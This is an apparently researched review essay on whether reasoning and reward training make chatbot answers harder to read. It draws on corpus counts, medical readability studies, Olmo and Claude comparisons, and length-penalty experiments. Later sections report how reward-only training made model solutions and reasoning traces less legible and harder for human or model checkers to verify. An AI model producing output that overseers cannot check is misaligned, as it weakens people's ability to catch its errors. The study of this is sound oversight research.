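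The differences between models are more informative. All the text went through the same program, but the use of rare word pairs fell a good deal in the frontier models' writing and hardly at all in the writing of the Llama models or the Olmo base model. The program's tendency toward common wording cannot explain this difference on its own, though prose that already uses common wording has less room to change in that direction. The consistency of the pattern matters more than any single result, because the researchers ran well over 200 significance tests without correcting for the number of tests, and about one in 20 would pass by chance.

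Clark and colleagues infer the difficulty of this text from earlier experiments, most of which used sentences written for the purpose, and nobody was observed reading the text itself. The size of the effect on a reader is therefore unknown and could be tiny. If a model uses some construction ten extra times in 1,000 words, and each instance slows the reader by a fifth of a second, that adds two seconds to about four minutes of reading. If each instance instead makes the reader spend three seconds rereading the line, it adds half a minute.

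Measures of predictability are also worst at capturing rereading. A Chinese news report, *会“说人话”的AI为何“读不懂人话”* (张, 2026), describes an American experiment that tracked the eyes of 368 adults and compared their reading with predictions from more than 400 language models. Predictability explained how quickly people recognised a word, but not why they reread sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. Counts of rare word pairs may therefore miss some of the difficulty, especially where a noun is used as a verb.

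The evidence is also stronger for some of the six constructions than for others. The eye-tracking study of Guardian articles found much stronger support for predictability than for grammatical distance, so the large models' excess of rare word pairs is a better reason to expect slower reading than their longer dependencies are. The Navy's experiments with simplified texts suggest that slower reading doesn't necessarily mean less understanding.

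### The three Olmo models

The Olmo results bear most directly on reasoning training. Clark and colleagues tested three versions of Olmo 3 of equal size: the base model, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes a reasoning trace first. The excess of difficult constructions relative to the round-trip versions grew from base to Instruct to Think. Olmo Think is far smaller than the frontier models but had as large an excess of rare word pairs, so size or commercial polish can't be what produces the style.

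The Physics arXiv Blog (2026) concludes in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* that the effect grows with the kind of training that improves coding and mathematics. However, the three models are not a series in which developers added reasoning training one step at a time.

Olmo Instruct had reasoning training too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers first trained the base model on worked examples with long reasoning traces, then used the result as the starting point for both Think and Instruct. Both were then trained on preferred and rejected answers, and finally with RLVR. During RLVR, the small Instruct model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 23.5 to 44.3 percent. If RLVR alone made sentences harder, Instruct's sentences should be harder too. Instruct does use more of the difficult constructions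 than the base model, but its word pairs and verbs remained close to those in the student essays.

The two branches differ in several other ways. Instruct learned partly from answers by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, while Think learned from examples that included long traces, so each may have picked up the habits of its examples. To limit Instruct's rambling, the developers chose preference examples in which the better chat answer was at most 100 tokens longer or shorter than the worse one. Their testers also tried out candidate versions and almost always preferred the more concise one. Selecting versions this way could account for some of Instruct's plainness. The concise version had lower mathematics scores at that stage but ended up stronger after RLVR.

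The developers tuned Instruct to give shorter answers, but Think uses more of the difficult constructions. This does not fit well with the idea that brevity makes prose dense. A model can shorten an answer by saying less, without packing more into each sentence. Clark and colleagues' second experiment tests whether directly penalizing every token has a different effect.

Some of the differences came from how the models were tested. Because of a technical mismatch, Olmo Think ran under its own default instruction instead of the one the other chat models received, which was to be helpful and natural in a casual conversation. The base model could not hold a conversation, so the full three-way comparison covers only essays. It wrote its essays by continuing a document that ended in "Essay:", while the other two models responded to a request.

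Researchers could test the effect of RLVR more cleanly by running the same counts on the saved copies of Think from just before and just after RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues also released models that were trained with RLVR on mathematics or code directly from the base model, without first training on example answers or preferences. If those models' answers contained more rare word pairs than the base model's, RLVR would be a much more likely cause.

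### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, during the study, and Clark and colleagues tested it on the same conversations, coding tasks and essays as Opus 5. The newer model scored lower on the measures of difficulty in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the two models' margins of error did not overlap. The direction is clear, although the 19 results aren't independent, because the measures are related. A sentence with a rare word pair, for instance, usually also scores badly on the other measure of predictability.

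An October update to *AI Tells* (2026), by the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared articles by ten models with pre-ChatGPT human articles on 9,974 matched topics. It scored the articles for mannered prose, meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, which is close to what Clark and colleagues count as inanimate subjects. Opus 5.5 scored 37 percent lower than Opus 5, but still about 1.6 times as high as the human articles. Opus 5 assigned these scores, including those for its own articles.

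A simpler measure, which needs no judge, is how far a model's overall word use differs from people's. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a difference of 0.064 for Opus 5 and 0.052 for Opus 5.5, a fall of 19 percent. The equivalent figure rose by 8 percent between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

The first premise therefore doesn't hold for all recent models. By these measures, one of the most prominent model families became easier to read from one version to the next, so a user's experience will depend on which model they use and when.

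However, Graphite found almost as many tells in Opus 5.5 (2,548) as in Opus 5 (2,666). Opus 5.5 hardly ever writes "is genuinely", which Opus 5 used often, but it writes "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. A phrase like "can help you" takes almost no effort to read, so a model's writing can become easier to process while staying just as recognisable.

### Whether readers have simply seen too much of it

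In July 2026, an OpenAI employee offered the rival explanation that heavy use has made readers notice mannerisms that were always there. This is plausible, because someone who consults the same chatbot every day reads far more of its prose than of any one human author's, and a phrase that passes unnoticed once can become irritating by the hundredth time. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the original Graphite study, shows how much repetition there is to notice. For example, articles by Claude Opus 5 used the phrase "less like a … and more like" at roughly 105 times the human rate.

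The evidence also doesn't rule out the theory. The premise is about change over time, but Clark and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2, the models in the complaint that reached Altman, or any other large commercial model from before 2026. Their older chat model, a small Llama from 2024, wrote more plainly, but its size makes it a poor stand-in for the chatbots people were using at the time. The excess over human writing in September 2026 could therefore have been just as large two years earlier.

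Readers' overexposure to certain phrases cannot explain differences between counts, though, because a program did the counting. It counted more rare word pairs in Olmo Think's writing than in Olmo Instruct's, and fewer difficult constructions in Opus 5.5's writing than in Opus 5's.

Many mannerisms also weren't always present in models' writing. Druck found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shared only 45 percent of their tells. The score for mannered prose rose by 19 percent between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 5, while 11 of the best-known tells became weaker in every model family, by 21 to 50 percent on average. Complaints have continued even as the habits that readers first learned to recognise have been fading, which is the reverse of what we would expect if people were only noticing old habits.

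Some users seem to find the text hard to follow, not just tiresome. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes a translator that Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist there, built to help people understand the dense output of Claude's coding agent. The translator received more than a million views on the social network X. Many viewers may have come for the joke, but readers who were only tired of the style would have little use for a translator.

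Exposure might even make the writing easier to process. Words are more predictable when readers have seen them together before, so a pair such as "verified red" becomes less surprising to someone who sees it every day. The Physics arXiv Blog makes this point but adds that working memory limits the benefit. Practice won't shorten the distance between a subject and its verb. If this is right, heavy users may find the style more annoying but less difficult than newcomers do, and their complaints would be a poor guide to newcomers' experience. Researchers could test this by timing both groups as they read the same answers.

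## Whether answers suit non-expert readers

People who are new to a chatbot's style are often new to the subject they ask about, so they can struggle with technical terms as well as hard sentences. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, imagine someone asking why sleep apnea is dangerous and being told that it "leads to intermittent hypoxia during sleep due to upper airway obstruction". Simpler grammar wouldn't help a reader who doesn't know that hypoxia means a shortage of oxygen.

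Qiu and colleagues suspected that more advanced reasoning might make answers more technical and so harder for laypeople to follow. Researchers have studied this mostly with medical questions, where the public needs plain answers and doctors can judge the content.

### Plain answers on request

For their benchmark, RepQA, Qiu and colleagues took 533 questions and reference answers from 27 public health resources. Typical questions are "How can I quit smoking?" and "What is the Mediterranean Diet?" Specialists removed the items that were too technical. The researchers then asked 25 models to answer every question at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6 and without medical jargon.

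They measured readability in two ways. One was the Flesch-Kincaid grade itself. The other was the share of words that appear on a list of 2,058 terms from a Harvard medical dictionary:

professional score = 100% × (medical terms ÷ total words).

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4.1 turn each reference answer into a multiple-choice question. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then tried to pick the right option given the tested model's answer. If it succeeded, the answer counted as accurate. GPT-4o-mini could answer early versions of the questions from its own knowledge, so the researchers had them revised until seeing the tested model's answer made a difference. This method tests whether an answer contains the necessary information. It doesn't test whether a patient would understand the answer, because GPT-4o-mini knows medical terms like "hypoxia" that a patient might not.

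These are the averages over all 533 questions for six of the models, three of which can write a reasoning trace before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Reading grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | Yes | 3.8 | 3.3% | 84% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Yes | 4.0 | 3.3% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5.0 | 3.1% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 4.4 | 2.9% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional | 8.6 | 3.3% | 83% |
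| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 6.5 | 3.1% | 80% |

OpenAI's reasoning models wrote at lower reading grade levels than its other models did. The opposite was true at Anthropic, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first model with an optional reasoning mode, wrote two grade levels higher than its predecessor. At both companies, the reasoning models used slightly more medical terms, with two or three more per 1,000 words.

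Answers could be both accurate and very easy to read. o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the two most accurate of all 25 models, and o4-mini's answers averaged almost five grades lower than Claude's. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B had the lowest average grade, 3.5, which was barely below o4-mini's, but it was also the least accurate model, at 69 percent.

Most of the models missed the target, as Qiu and colleagues say, but 16 of the 25 averaged below grade 6, which is simpler than the instruction required. The researchers also asked four open models, two of them reasoning models, to write at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. All four wrote harder text when asked for a higher grade, but the increase was too small, and they fell furthest short at the higher levels.

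Reasoning models can use short words and sentences when asked. But most patients don't tell a chatbot what reading grade to write for, and the models may not write simply unprompted.

### The same company, with and without reasoning

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, tested eight chatbots on the companies' own websites with 48 questions about mental health. Twenty questions came from published research and Google searches, and 28 came from patients and families at a hospital in Gansu province, China. The researchers asked each chatbot every question once, in English, and gave no instructions about style or length. Two psychiatrists rated the quality of the information without knowing which chatbot had written each answer.

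The eight chatbots included three pairs of a standard and a reasoning version from the same company. The quality scores below come from DISCERN, a checklist for judging how clear, balanced and complete health information is. A score from 27 to 38 counts as poor, so none of these chatbots scored well.

| Standard / reasoning version | Reading grade | Quality (DISCERN) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 / Sonnet 4.5 Think | 10.2 / 14.5 | 32.0 / 32.5 |
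| GPT-5.2 / GPT-5.2 Think | 12.9 / 13.1 | 32.0 / 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 12.5 / 11.7 | 33.0 / 31.0 |

Claude's answers became much harder to read with reasoning, by all six readability formulas in the study, without getting significantly better. GPT-5.2's answers got better, with no significant change in difficulty on five of the six formulas. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave significantly worse information than its standard model, and its answers were, if anything, a little easier to read. None of the three pairs showed a significant rise in both quality and difficulty, as would be expected if reasoning improved answers at the expense of readability.

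Wang and colleagues questioned GPT-5.2, also the model in the complaint that reached Altman, in the first ten days of February 2026, shortly after the town hall. Both versions wrote at about grade 13, well above the sixth-grade level that American medical bodies recommend for patients. By this measure, choosing the version that reasoned less would barely have helped a user who found the prose heavy.

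The pairs don't all test the same thing. Sonnet 4.5 is a single model whose reasoning users can switch on or off, so both of its scores come from a model that has had reasoning training, and the gap between them reflects the effect of writing a trace before answering. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 differently from the same base model, so that pair comes closer to testing reasoning training itself, though other parts of their training also differ. It is also the pair in which the reasoning model's answers had the lower grade.

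Claude's large increase needs a closer look, because it may have more to do with layout than with vocabulary. The Flesch-Kincaid grade and the Flesch reading ease score, which Wang and colleagues also report, depend on the same two quantities: words per sentence (*w*) and syllables per word (*s*). For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the median scores were 10.2 and 38.0, which gives

0.39*w* + 11.8*s* − 15.59 = 10.2

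206.835 − 1.015*w* − 84.6*s* = 38.0.

The solution is about 9 words per sentence and 1.89 syllables per word without reasoning, and about 19 words and 1.93 syllables with it. This is only an estimate, because the two medians may come from different answers, but it suggests that longer sentences account for nearly four of the 4.3 extra grade levels.

Nine words is very short for a sentence about psychiatric treatment. The standard version probably wrote many headings and bullet points, which the calculator counted as sentences, while the reasoning version wrote more paragraphs. Both versions used long words, and if formatting explains the difference in sentence length, a patient might not have found the reasoning version's answers any harder to read.

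### Why different companies' models make a poor comparison

Most medical studies of this kind compare models from different companies, often DeepSeek-R1 with ChatGPT. Several found R1 harder to read. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated clinical guidance for patellar dislocation* reports a median reading grade level of 14.4 for R1 and 11.3 for ChatGPT-4o on questions about a dislocated kneecap. *Utility of large language models as information tools for nursing care* reports an average of 13.0 for R1 and 11.4 for ChatGPT on gout, with no significant difference in their reliability scores.

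Other studies found the reverse. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review that covered 105 articles on patient education, describes one study in which R1's answers about spinal surgery had the lowest reading grade of any model tested. In another, R1 explained knee ligament surgery more clearly than ChatGPT, whose answers were more comprehensive but had a higher reading level.

Even when these results agree, they can't show whether reasoning training makes answers harder to read. R1 and ChatGPT-4o also differ in their pretraining text, size, the example answers they learned from, and the preferences of the people who rated their answers. Each company also chooses its own system prompt and formatting style. Any of these could account for a difference of two or three grade levels.

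Differences as large as R1's 1.6 extra grades on gout are common between non-reasoning models. In Wang and colleagues' study, the standard versions of Claude and GPT-5.2 were 2.7 grades apart. The spread was wider in *Balancing Accuracy and Readability*, a comparison of answers about torn shoulder tendons, where three non-reasoning models had grade levels of 6.5 (DeepSeek-V3), 8.9 (ChatGPT-4o) and 11.6 (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash).

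Comparing models across companies is also getting harder, since most leading models now have some reasoning training. *Patient-facing diabetic foot information from large language models* compares five models from 2026 on 24 questions. Their averages ranged from 9.5 for DeepSeek-V4 to 12.4 for xAI's Grok 4.3, and GPT-5.5 Thinking had the middle average, 11.8. No answer met all six of the study's readability targets.

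The same difficulty affects a comparison that at first looks like a direct test. In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) asked two models to rewrite biomedical abstracts for a reader with a basic high school education. They describe one, Mistral-Small 3, as "instruction-tuned" and the other, Qwen2.5 32B, as "reasoning-augmented". They compared both models' rewrites with human experts' rewrites of a public set of 750 abstracts.

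| Rewritten by | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Dale-Chall grade | Similarity in meaning | Length against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 12.7 | 9.4 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Mistral-Small 3 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.5 | 12.4 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third column of figures is BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how closely two texts match in meaning. Qwen's text was slightly simpler by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, but it matched the original slightly less closely and kept less of its vocabulary. Githinji and colleagues consider Mistral the more careful of the two and link the difference to the models' designs.

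There are good reasons to doubt that reasoning training produced this difference. The models come from different companies and differ in size. Qwen also returned usable answers for only 59 to 76 percent of the abstracts in the main set, depending on its settings, compared with 81 percent for Mistral, so the averages cover different texts. Qwen's label as a reasoning model is also questionable. Githinji and colleagues cite only the general report on the Qwen2.5 family, and the model they name is an ordinary chat model. Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size is called QwQ-32B.

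Comparing the models with the human rewrites may be more useful than comparing them with each other. The experts made the abstracts longer, while both models made them shorter. The experts' versions were the hardest of the three by Flesch-Kincaid, but scored almost three grades lower on Dale-Chall. Dale-Chall counts unfamiliar words, and it matched readers' ratings better in Cachola and colleagues' study. The models seem to have shortened sentences more readily than they avoided technical words.

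### School pupils and the "Expert's Curse"

*Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions from Nepal's science and mathematics textbooks for grades 5 to 10. Human graders who knew the curriculum marked every answer pass or fail on seven criteria. An answer passed on clarity if it used language suited to the grade level, avoided jargon and followed a logical order. It passed on solution accuracy if the result and all the steps were right.

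| Model | Solution accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.1% | 77.5% |

Acharya and colleagues call the gap between the columns the "Expert's Curse". They compare the models to specialists who have forgotten what it is like not to know the material, saying the models skip steps or use university vocabulary with ten-year-olds. They write that Kimi K2 gave a correct but badly explained answer in nearly 22.5 percent of cases. That may be slightly too high, because some of the unclear answers may also have been among the 4.9 percent that were wrong. If the graders marked every answer for both correctness and clarity, the true figure lies between 17.6 and 22.5 percent, which is still a large share.

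But the gap doesn't show that the models are worse at explaining than at solving, because the criterion for explanations may be stricter. Marking human teachers' explanations of the same problems would provide a baseline.

The differences between the models are evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and clarity. Kimi K2 was both the least accurate of the four and the least clear. Claude Sonnet 4, which has an optional reasoning mode, was the most accurate and only 0.3 points less clear than GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released before its reasoning models. This is weak evidence about the effects of training, because it comes from only four models, each from a different company.

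Acharya and colleagues also found that the models did worst on some of the easiest material, averaging 0.90 for grade 5 mathematics compared with 0.97 for grade 9. They infer that teaching young children requires a kind of simplicity that the models lack. That may be right, but the average combines seven criteria, including whether the examples suited Nepal. Kimi K2 failed that criterion 39 percent of the time in grade 5 mathematics. So part of the drop is due to unfamiliar examples, such as sums in US dollars, rather than explanations that were too advanced.

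### Why better answers can still be harder

Some medical studies found that the most reliable answers were among the hardest to read. In the study of torn shoulder tendons, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the most reliable information at the highest reading grade level, and DeepSeek-V3 gave less reliable information at the lowest. Neither is a reasoning model, so reasoning training can't explain the link between reliability and reading difficulty there. In *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients*, which compares six models on an eye disease common in old age, Grok 4 scored highest for reliability and had some of the highest reading grades.

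One explanation is that the raters reward completeness. Suppose a patient asks whether they can stop taking an antidepressant now that they feel well. "Don't stop suddenly; ask your doctor first" is correct and easy to read. A fuller answer would explain how to reduce the dose, which withdrawal symptoms to expect and how to tell them from a relapse. A psychiatrist with a checklist would give the fuller answer a higher score, but a readability formula would probably rate it harder to read. The added content causes the extra difficulty, and the same trade-off between completeness and readability would apply to a model with no reasoning training.

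The pattern is far from universal. Across all the answers in Wang and colleagues' study, the correlations between quality and readability scores were at most 0.22, so one score explains no more than about 5 percent of the variation in the other. *Readability and Quality of Chatbot Responses to Periodontal Patient Queries* compares R1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on gum disease and reports significant differences in reading grade but none in quality. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* reports that Claude's answers about heart attacks were easier to read than ChatGPT's, with significantly lower reading grades, and were correct more often. Claude got 20 of its 25 answers right, compared with 17 of ChatGPT's.

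In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 tied for the highest accuracy, with median scores of 5. GPT-5.4's answers had a median reading grade of 16.1, the level of a university graduate, yet the median rating for understandability was 4 for every chatbot in the study. Chatbots with the same median can still differ in understandability, but the raters evidently found GPT-5.4's answers easier to understand than their reading grade would suggest.

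Very few of these researchers asked laypeople whether they could follow the answers. Wang and colleagues recruited volunteers without medical training, but only to rate empathy, and told them to disregard readability. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which five doctors rated chatbots' replies to patients' questions for accuracy and completeness, and ten laypeople rated how easy the replies were to understand. The ChatGPT answers that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Google's Gemini, the paper instead reports that laypeople placed more trust in the answers that doctors rated as more accurate.

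The ChatGPT result fits the completeness explanation. It concerns different answers from one chatbot, so a difference in training can't account for it. But the panel had only ten people, with an average age of about 25, and they were unusually well educated, since all of them had a degree or were studying for one. They also rated how easy an answer felt, which doesn't test whether they understood it. To find out whether a patient has understood an answer about antidepressants, a researcher would have to ask what the patient now intends to do with the tablets.

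## Whether rewarding correct answers makes writing less clear

A direct way to test what reasoning training does to a model's answers is to reward one model only for correct answers and see how its writing changes. Comparing finished chatbots can't show this, because they differ in too many other ways. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first direct demonstration with human readers in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. OpenAI published the paper in July 2024, two months before it released o1.

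### Correct solutions that people could not follow

The researchers started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had been trained on human-written mathematics but had received little of the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They then trained it on grade-school word problems. In one, the model had to find the total weight of a container holding a frog, a toad, a beetle, a snake and a bird, given how each animal's weight compared with the frog's. The reward depended only on whether the final number was correct, apart from a small KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model drifts from its original version.

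The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it started solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, most of the solutions were unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct. At around 8,000 training steps, the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and showed them solutions written before training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps. The contractors had 45 seconds, and no calculator or scratch paper, to decide whether each solution was valid. The instructions told them to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics. Half of the solutions were correct. The study collected 15,983 judgements, including those of solutions from a second training method designed to keep them checkable.

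Before the model was trained, the contractors could reliably tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. With the trained model's solutions, they were noticeably less accurate and took longer to reach a correct verdict. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch its mistakes.

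The 45-second time limit makes this result harder to interpret. A typical adult reads about 180 words in that time, and a solution that works through a problem three times can easily be longer. Some contractors may have run out of time on text they could have followed, and the instructions warned them that this might happen. The error rate therefore reflects both length and unclear writing. The evidence that the writing itself was unclear comes from the researchers' own reading of sample solutions.

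The problems may also have become harder. Kirchner and colleagues used only problems for which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions. As a model improves, the problems it still sometimes gets wrong tend to be the difficult ones, which are also harder for people to check.

### Bloat and compression

The solutions in this experiment became hard to follow as they got longer. Clark and colleagues suspect that today's chatbots have the opposite problem of packing too much meaning into too few words. Both problems make text harder to use, but they need different explanations.

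Suppose three pens cost £4.50 and a pupil asks what five would cost. A bloated answer shows that one pen costs £1.50 and five cost £7.50, then adds a ratio that confirms this, a doubt about the ratio and a new attempt. The pupil has to find the argument among the repetitions. If the answer is compressed to "unit 1.5, ×5, 7.5", the pupil has to reconstruct the argument from those notes.

One possible cause of bloat is that extra text helps the model. A second method can expose a mistake in the first, so a model that checks its work will be right more often and training will strengthen the habit. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that much of the extra length is a by-product of the training algorithm. They analysed PPO, the algorithm that Kirchner and colleagues used. PPO takes the credit or blame for a final answer and averages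 it over every token in the response. With the usual settings, the average loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is roughly proportional to

−R ÷ T,

where T is the number of tokens and R is how much better or worse the result was than the algorithm had estimated.

A wrong answer with R = −1 has a loss proportional to 1/1,000 at 1,000 tokens and 1/4,000 at 4,000 tokens, so the longer answer has the lower loss. For a right answer with R = 1, the figures are −1/1,000 and −1/4,000, so the shorter answer has the lower loss. Training on problems that the model keeps failing should therefore lengthen its responses, while training on problems it can solve should shorten them.

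Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt earned the same negative reward, yet the model's responses grew longer as the loss fell. When they used problems that the model sometimes solved, its responses got shorter as its accuracy rose.

They then gave two small reasoning models, both derived from DeepSeek-R1, a second round of training on eight solvable problems. Average response length fell by 54 percent for one and 40 percent for the other, and average accuracy rose slightly. Both models scored 1.2 to 3.2 points lower on three mathematics tests, but gains on a multiple-choice science test more than offset those losses.

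Other researchers have explained the extra length differently. Many developers now use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem. Liu and colleagues argue that it favours long wrong answers because it divides the penalty by the length of the response. Fatemi and colleagues reply that a longer response also has more terms in the sum being divided. They argue that the algorithm makes every token of a wrong answer less likely, including the one that ends it, so the model learns not to stop there. Both groups agree that wrong answers lead to longer text.

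This theory doesn't fit OpenAI's experiment very well. Under the theory, a model that gets most problems right should write less, but the solutions in that experiment kept getting longer while accuracy was high. The model may have kept adding methods because they helped.

Neither explanation gives the model a reason to leave out words that a reader needs, so compression must have another cause.

### Charging for every token

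In their second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested the effect of a length penalty on Qwen2.5, a small chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. For example, the description might list mailing as the event, "he" as the sender, "the kids" as the recipient and "a book" as the thing mailed. The checking program accepted both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids".

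The reward was

reward = correct × well-formed − λ × number of tokens.

The first two terms are each 1 or 0, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token. At λ = 0.03, a correct sentence scores 0.03 higher if the model leaves out an optional "that". The difference is small, but it recurs thousands of times.

The researchers set the charge λ to 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, and the strength of the KL penalty, β (beta), to 0 or 0.04. They ran each of the eight combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs.

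The KL penalty limits how far the model's preferences can move. Clark and colleagues show that, if training reaches the best balance between the two penalties, it multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by

e^(λΔ/β),

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. Imagine a model that starts out choosing each wording half the time, with β at 0.04 and one token to save. It would end up choosing the shorter wording 56 percent of the time at λ = 0.01, 68 percent at 0.03 and 92 percent at 0.1. When β is 0, the formula has no limit and the shift continues for as long as training does.

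The results followed this pattern. With the KL penalty, the preference for shorter wordings rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98 percent of the time in the two trained constructions where the word is optional. People sometimes leave it out too, but they tend to keep it when the words after it are hard to predict.

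Clark and colleagues also tested constructions that the model had not practised.

| Construction | Longer and shorter wording | In training? | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause after a verb | knew (that) it was late | Yes | Over 98% short without the KL penalty |
| Object relative clause | the cake (that) Ana baked | Yes | Over 98% short without the KL penalty |
| Clause after an adjective | was sure (that) it was late | No | Consistent shift towards short |
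| Clause after "so" | whispered so (that) he could sleep | No | Consistent shift towards short |
| Possessive | the lid of the jar / the jar's lid | No | Shift only without the KL penalty |
| Passive | it was bitten by a dog / a dog bit it | No | No shift |
| Purpose | (in order) to save time | No | No shift |
| "All of" | all (of) the plates | No | Mostly short before training |

The habit of dropping "that" spread easily to other places where "that" is optional, but hardly any further. If the model had learned a general rule to save tokens, we would expect it to shorten the passive and the purpose clause too, since this usually saves two tokens, while dropping "that" saves one. Clark and colleagues describe a tendency towards compression that carries over to new constructions. These results suggest a narrower habit, at least in a model this small after 500 training steps.

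A shorter wording isn't always harder to read, either. Hardly anyone would struggle with "the jar's lid", and "to save time" is probably easier than "in order to save time". Of the shorter wordings in the table, only the object relative clause without "that" is among the six difficult constructions that Clark and colleagues counted in chatbots' writing. Nobody read the trained model's sentences to see whether they were harder to understand.

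The runs with no length penalty may be the most informative about reasoning training itself, because their reward depended only on whether the sentence was correct and well formed. When these runs also had no KL penalty, the model ended up using the shorter wording anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time. Rewarding correctness was enough to give the model a rigid style, but which style it learned depended on the random seed.

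Random drift is a hard way to explain the style of today's chatbots. The nine large models in the first experiment came from four companies, yet they shared the same excesses. Random drift should have moved some of them in the opposite direction. A shared pressure would explain the pattern better, though similar training data could also have caused it.

### Why developers charge for length

The event-description task required no problem-solving, and the model wrote no reasoning trace. The experiment therefore shows how a length penalty can affect grammar, but the result applies to reasoning training only if developers add such a penalty.

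Some researchers do add one. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports testing a reward with the same basic form, at λ = 0.005, on school mathematics problems. The model was again small, with about a billion parameters. After 50 training steps, its average solution length had fallen from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and its accuracy from 53.9 to 35.6 percent.

The reward formula explains why training favored shorter and worse answers. Calculated from those test results, the average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 at the start to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209 at the end. This run included a KL penalty of 0.04, the same strength as in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, but the penalty did not prevent the collapse.

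Length penalties don't have to reduce accuracy. In *DLER* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used a simple penalty that cuts responses off at a length limit. They shortened reasoning models' output by more than 70 percent and achieved higher accuracy than earlier methods. They attribute the accuracy losses in earlier attempts to poorly tuned training.

In both cases the length penalty was separate from the reward for correct answers, and in the first case the penalty worked against that reward. This makes it hard to attribute the compression to rewarding correct answers. Reasoning training might still cause compression indirectly, if it makes models write so much that developers add a length penalty. NVIDIA's researchers say they did their work because models' outputs were unnecessarily long.

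### Reasoning that another model can use

Two studies from 2026 examined how training that rewards only correct answers affects the reasoning traces of newer models. Both used a language model in place of human readers.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, which could already write a reasoning trace before answering. They used 1,250 logic and common-sense questions and rewarded only correct answers. A second model then rated how easy the traces were to follow on four sets of new problems.

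| Test problems | Legibility before | Legibility after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed hard reasoning (BBEH) | 91.2 | 88.7 | +3.2 |
| Logic grids (ZebraLogicBench) | 93.4 | 91.2 | +5.7 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 94.9 | 93.0 | −0.4 |
| Formal logic (FOLIO) | 93.1 | 91.4 | +2.5 |

Legibility fell on all four sets, but only by an average of 2.1 points out of 100. That is less than a tenth of a point on the rater's original scale of 0 to 4, and a person might not notice the difference. On the murder mysteries, the traces became less legible even though accuracy did not improve.

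Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried their own method, REMUL, which rewards a model when other models can continue its partial reasoning and reach the same answer. After they added a separate step of training for correctness, the model's average legibility was 94.1, up from 93.2 before training, and its accuracy was 1.8 points higher. A model can evidently improve on both measures at once, though training only for correctness raised accuracy by about a point more.

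In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checker could use a model's reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, then deleted the final answer from each reasoning trace. GPT-4o-mini tried to work out the answer from the rest of the trace, once with the question and once without it. If it gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

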